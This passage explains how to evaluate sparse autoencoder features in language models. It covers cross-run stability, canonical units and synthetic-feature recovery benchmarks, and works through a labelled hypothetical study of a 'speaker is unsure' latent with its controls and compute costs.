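How much instability matters depends on what the unstable latents do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starts, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% even with ten billion tokens.

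The unstable latents had little effect on the model. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents also tended to detect simpler things. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones.

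This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so about rare concepts. A latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects average performance, even if it fires on something as important as deception.

The unstable latents' directions also lay mostly within a smaller region of activation space, and this region closely matched across runs. Different runs may therefore be using different directions to describe the same region, much as two people can draw a map's grid lines at different angles and still cover the same ground. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the plane and found the other 80 features in almost every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the explanation can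 work, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

Features are harder to compare between different language models, because the models' dimensions don't correspond and cosine similarity is therefore meaningless. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired latents that fired on the same tokens, much as Bricken and colleagues did to find their 0.91 match for Arabic script. They then measured whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in both models. One measure finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the two sets of directions and averages those correlations. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents.

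The match in arrangement is far too close to be accidental, but it covers only a selected minority of latent pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that mainly fired on punctuation or formatting, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner, which typically left about 20%. They accept that a notable share of latents are specific to one dictionary. Their result supports claims about how groups of concepts, such as emotions or months, are arranged more than it supports claims about a particular latent.

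### Is there a basic set of features?

If many sets of features can describe the same activations, there may be no single correct set to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

One test of completeness added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the latent mostly duplicated what was already there. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a 768-latent dictionary, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

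A larger dictionary is more complete, but its latents may be less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents describes a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination and use only one at a time, so the pressure for sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but they explained only 55%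 of the variation in the directions.

They advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Their experiments covered two small language models, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Gerasimov and colleagues' findings fit this view more than they count against it. Researchers can use a reproducible region to decide where to look, but if several sets of latents describe it equally well, there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the network's own.

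### Recovering known features

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features when they generate the data themselves. Korznikov and colleagues, who also devised the frozen baselines, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over many inputs. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

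They then made some features far more common than others, as in real text:

| Design | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | About 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |

(Matryoshka dictionaries contain smaller dictionaries that must also work by themselves, which encourages general features.)

The dictionaries recovered mainly the most common features. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. A dictionary can therefore miss the rarest half and still reconstruct its input almost as well, which helps explain how a low recovery rate can go with a good reconstruction.

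These conditions may be harsher than those in real models. If every active feature has a strength of 1, the interference along any other feature's direction is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. Roughly 40 absent features would then appear at least as strong as one that is present. This makes wrong solutions easier to reach, though TopK's results with equal frequencies show that recovery is still possible.

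*SynthSAEBench* is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The same calculation gives interference of only 0.21, so practically no absent feature would look as strong as a present one. Its features are also more realistic, because some tend to occur together and others form hierarchies in which "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

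This is the test mentioned earlier in which linear probes detected the features better than the best dictionary's latents did. The features were therefore easy to read from the activations, but the dictionaries had not fully separated them.

Better reconstruction didn't mean better features here either. Matching Pursuit, a design that chooses its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse, because it was using the overlap between features to fit the data.

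*SynthSAEBench* presents these results as a minimum standard, because a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. The results give good reason to doubt that reconstruction proves recovery, since one clear counterexample is enough. They are weaker evidence for any particular recovery rate in a real model, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they occur together. The paper also acknowledges that real networks may have structure its data lacks.

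Even the ranking of designs depends on these choices. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best in *SynthSAEBench*, whose data has the kind of hierarchy they suit. But they recovered only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has no hierarchy. Some patterns also hold on real models, where Matryoshka dictionaries tend to have better latents than their reconstruction suggests, and supervised probes beat latents.

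### Which claims need a unique latent

If a second run had no counterpart to the dashboard latent, some claims about dashboards would be unaffected, because they concern only that latent or can be tested without it.

| Claim | If the latent isn't unique |
|---|---|
| This latent fires on dashboards | Still holds, as a description of one dictionary |
| The activations carry information about dashboards | Still holds if a probe on the raw activations finds it |
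| Adding this direction makes the model write about dashboards | Still holds, because the direction works the same wherever it came from |
| This latent is the network's unit for dashboards | Unsupported, because other latents may describe the same activity as well |
| The network has 40 features for parts of a car | Unsupported, because the count depends on the run and the dictionary's size |
| The network has no feature for deception, because the dictionary has none | Unsupported, because another run may find one |

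The last claim matters most for safety, and training more dictionaries helps only partly. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding a latent for deception, five runs would all miss it about 17% of the time. But the runs may not be independent. They could all miss a concept if it is too rare to improve the reconstruction, or if more specific latents always absorb it.

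## A full test of one feature claim

A dispute about one latent usually involves several claims, and no single control can settle them all. The study below applies the controls together, in order. The latent and its results are made up, but the methods come from published work.

Suppose a dictionary for an open language model has 65,536 latents. One is labelled "the speaker is unsure", and the 20 examples that activate it most strongly all express doubt. Supporters of the label think the network learned to represent a speaker's doubt and uses that representation when generating text. Sceptics think the latent only detects words such as "might" and "perhaps".

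### Two published protocols

Korznikov and colleagues end their paper with a minimal protocol for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new dictionary design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen dictionaries alongside the new one, on the same data and with the same settings.
2. Score all four on the measures the argument relies on.
3. Use several random seeds where feasible.
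4. Compare the scores measure by measure, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers offering any kind of explanation state which behaviour they are explaining, which explanations they considered and how they measure error. Researchers should then report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the results are, how null models perform and what kind of claim they are making. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, because its purpose is to produce hypotheses.

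The main difference is that Korznikov and colleagues randomise parts of the dictionary to test its training, whereas Méloux and colleagues mainly randomise the network to test what it learned. The made-up study needs both protocols. The first specifies its baselines but applies only to whole dictionaries, while the second can be used for a single latent but leaves the choice of null model to the researcher.

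### Writing down the predictions

Neither list of steps includes fixing the predictions in advance, though Méloux and colleagues recommend preregistration elsewhere in their paper. Some recent studies preregister strictly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) used version control to lock its data split, its method and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any result on held-out data. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) used code that would not open a sealed test set if anyone had changed the plan.

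The label needs a definition first. Here, a speaker is unsure if they show less than full confidence in something they are stating. This excludes the model's own uncertainty about an answer, which Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, linked to a different set of latents in two real models. The researchers then commit to six predictions:

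1. Above a fixed threshold, at least 80% of the latent's firings are on speakers who are unsure.
2. It fires on at least half of the sentences that express doubt, both those with a hedging word such as "might" and those without.
3. It fires on at most 10% of sentences that contain a hedging word but express no doubt.
4. It separates doubt from near misses better than the best latent from any of 19 networks with random weights.
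5. At least four of five new dictionaries contain a matching latent.
6. Removing it harms the prediction of doubtful wording more than removing any of 99 similar latents does.

### Splitting the data

Text that helped someone find a latent can't also test it. For *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers used 60% of their data to train dictionaries, 20% to label latents and 20% to test interventions. The dictionary in this example already exists, so the researchers divide new documents into three parts:

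- **Finding.** They rank all 65,536 latents on 500 sentences with doubt and 500 without. The disputed latent comes first with an AUC of 0.90, far above the 0.58 or so that the best of that many uninformative latents would reach by chance.
- **Choosing.** They compare the ten best latents, keep the disputed one and set its threshold, which excludes the weakest 60% of its firings.
- **Testing.** They open this part once, after fixing everything else.

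They also seal a reserve in case the label has to change.

### Testing the label

To measure specificity, raters judge 200 random firings from each of three activation levels. They find doubt in 95% of the strong firings, 88% of the middle ones and 35% of the weak ones. Strong firings make up 10% of the total and middle ones 30%, so specificity above the threshold is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.95+0.30\times0.88}{0.40}\approx 90\%,$$

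with a 95% range of about 86% to 93%. The first prediction passes. With the weak firings included, specificity would be only 57%, so the claim has to state the threshold.

The next test addresses the sceptics' explanation. The researchers need a fixed list of hedging words, though words such as "could" don't always signal uncertainty (Katerenchuk and Levitan, *You should probably read this*, 2024). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a list that includes "perhaps", "might" and "unclear". Its rule is to ignore a match if "not" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. The researchers add spoken hedges such as "or something", which *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) covers.

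A language model then drafts four kinds of sentences, and people check them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly uses language models to write text that should not activate a latent and paraphrases that should.

For comparison, the researchers train a linear probe on the raw activations and a surface classifier on words, length and punctuation. Both learn from 800 other sentences of the same four kinds. This gives them an advantage over the latent, but the aim is to find out what information is available, not to hold a fair contest. The table gives the share of sentences that each one marks as unsure:

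| 200 sentences of each kind | Example | Latent | Raw probe | Surface classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt with a hedging word | "It might have been Tuesday." | 82% | 95% | 68% |
| Doubt without one | "Tuesday? Don't quote me on that." | 23% | 82% | 41% |
| Hedging word, no doubt | "You may sit down now." | 6% | 9% | 52% |
| Neither | "The shop opens at nine." | 1% | 4% | 22% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **75%** | **91%** | **59%** |

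The sceptics' explanation is wrong, because a detector of hedging words would fire on the third row as often as on the first and would be right exactly half the time. Luck in the search doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the search 19 times, the chosen latents score between 47% and 53%.

But the second prediction fails. The latent misses 77% of the doubt that speakers express without a hedging word. The raw probe finds most of this doubt, so the activations contain information that the latent misses. The researchers have to report this failure. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, reported that its preregistered measure got a correlation of +0.41, when it needed −0.6 or lower to pass.

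The supporters can propose a narrower label, "the speaker expresses doubt with a hedging word". The researchers test it on the reserved sentences, 200 new ones of the first kind and 200 of the third. The latent fires on 79% of the first kind and 7% of the third, for an accuracy of 86%, so the narrower label passes.

### Null models and new training runs

For the fourth prediction, the researchers give the network new random weights 19 times. Each time, they train a new dictionary, repeat the search and test the chosen latent on the reserve. The 19 accuracies range from 51% to 63%, so the trained network's 86% is the highest of the 20, which gives p = 0.05. Latents in random networks mostly detect single tokens, and a latent that detects "might" can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence. The result supports the claim that training produced this feature.

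In the three frozen dictionaries, the best latents score 84% with a frozen decoder, 83% with a soft-frozen one and 70% with a frozen encoder. With 400 sentences, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. Accuracy at detecting doubt is therefore no evidence that the latent's learned direction is right. Supporters of the feature claim need an intervention to test that direction.

The researchers also train five dictionaries on the original network from new random starts, and four contain a match. The prediction passes, but with only five runs, the true rate at which the latent reappears could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The supporters can say that the latent isn't an accident of one run, but not that nearly every run would produce it.

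### Changing the latent

The latent has scored well so far, but the network may not use it. Patel and colleagues tested 137 latents in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active when the model answered incorrectly, and removal barely changed accuracy for 68% of them.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses a measure that fits this case:

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

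Here $\Delta L_C$ is how much the model's prediction loss rises on the concept when the researcher removes the latent, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is how much it rises elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent passes if $S$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. In that study, 45% of 405 latents strongly linked to a concept passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that fired about as often and as strongly.

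In the made-up study, removing the latent raises the loss by 0.030 on doubtful wording and by 0.004 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.006. This gives $S$ = 4.3. The highest $S$ among 99 latents of similar size and firing rate is 2.2, so the sixth prediction passes with p = 0.01.

If the latent had failed, the researchers would have needed a positive control, a direction that should change the prediction, to check whether the test could detect an effect at all. In the real study, the test detected 90% of the positive controls in the smaller of two models, but the controls did not work in the larger one, so a failure there would have been little evidence against the latent.

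The researchers also raise the latent at several strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show why one strength isn't enough in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. When they raised a latent labelled as the model's disclaimers about being an AI, the disclaimers became rarer. At one strength, the model sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead. Even random directions of the same size reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

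Raising the made-up latent to its usual maximum increases the share of continuations that express doubt from 12% to 38%. None of the similar latents raises that share above 19%. At eight times the usual maximum, the model only repeats itself.

The supporters first claimed that the network has a feature for a speaker's doubt. They can now claim that, above a stated threshold, this latent detects doubt expressed with a hedging word, that the network's training produced the latent, and that the network's predictions of such wording depend on it. They can't claim that it represents doubt in general. They also can't claim that other latents in the dictionary are as clear, because nobody sampled them at random.

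### What the controls cost

Most of the computing time goes into training dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each of theirs, which had a similar number of latents. At that rate, the made-up study would cost:

| Control | New dictionaries | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with random weights | 19 | 228 |
| New random starts | 5 | 60 |
| Frozen dictionaries | 3 | 36 |
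| **Total** | **27** | **324** |

That is 13.5 days on one GPU. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours per dictionary, which would double the total.

Méloux and colleagues say that null models need not take much compute, because several require a single pass through the network or less. This is true for probes, but testing a claim about a latent takes more, because repeating the whole analysis on a random network includes training a dictionary for it. Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks, and correcting for five measures would raise that to 99 networks and 1,188 GPU-hours.

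Researchers can reduce the work by stopping as soon as one of the 19 random networks matches the trained one, because p can then be no lower than 0.10. Whoever publishes a dictionary could also train the random-network, frozen and reseeded versions once and release them for everyone who studies its latents.

The other controls are quick enough to run routinely. Writing down predictions and splitting the data take almost no effort. Raw probes, surface baselines and shuffled labels can reuse stored activations. For a small dictionary on a two-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues measured about 3 minutes for sparse probing and 9 for autointerp scores, not counting any initial setup. Larger models take longer; *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that sparse probing took 2 minutes on a two-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes on a nine-billion-parameter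 one.

Checking near misses and samples of firings mostly takes people's time. In the made-up study, people judge about 2,600 sentences and firings after the search, which takes roughly 14 hours at 20 seconds each.

Interventions on a single latent require no new training, and gradients can help choose which latents to test. A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change in a latent, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradients with linear probes as predictors of what happens when a researcher removes a latent. Gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases and probes in only 17–35%. (A probe can do worse than a coin toss here because it may predict no change at all.)

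### The control each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence researchers usually offer | Control it needs | What a failed control means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the label fits | Top-activating examples, an autointerp score or a probe score | Firings from the whole activation range, near misses, new examples of the concept and a surface baseline | The label is too broad, too narrow or wrong, though the latent may still detect something else |
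| Typicality: most latents are as clear | A gallery of chosen latents | A random sample with the unclear latents left in | Some latents are clear, but the gallery doesn't represent the dictionary |
| Origin: the network learned it | Good scores on the trained network | The same analysis on networks with random weights | The score is no evidence of learning, though the label may still fit |
| Uniqueness: another run finds it | One dictionary | New dictionaries from different random starts | The latent describes one dictionary and may not be the network's own unit |
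| Use: the output depends on it | Promoted tokens or one striking steering example | Removing and raising the latent, compared with similar latents and a positive control | If the positive control worked, there is no evidence that the network relies on this latent, though other latents may carry the same information |
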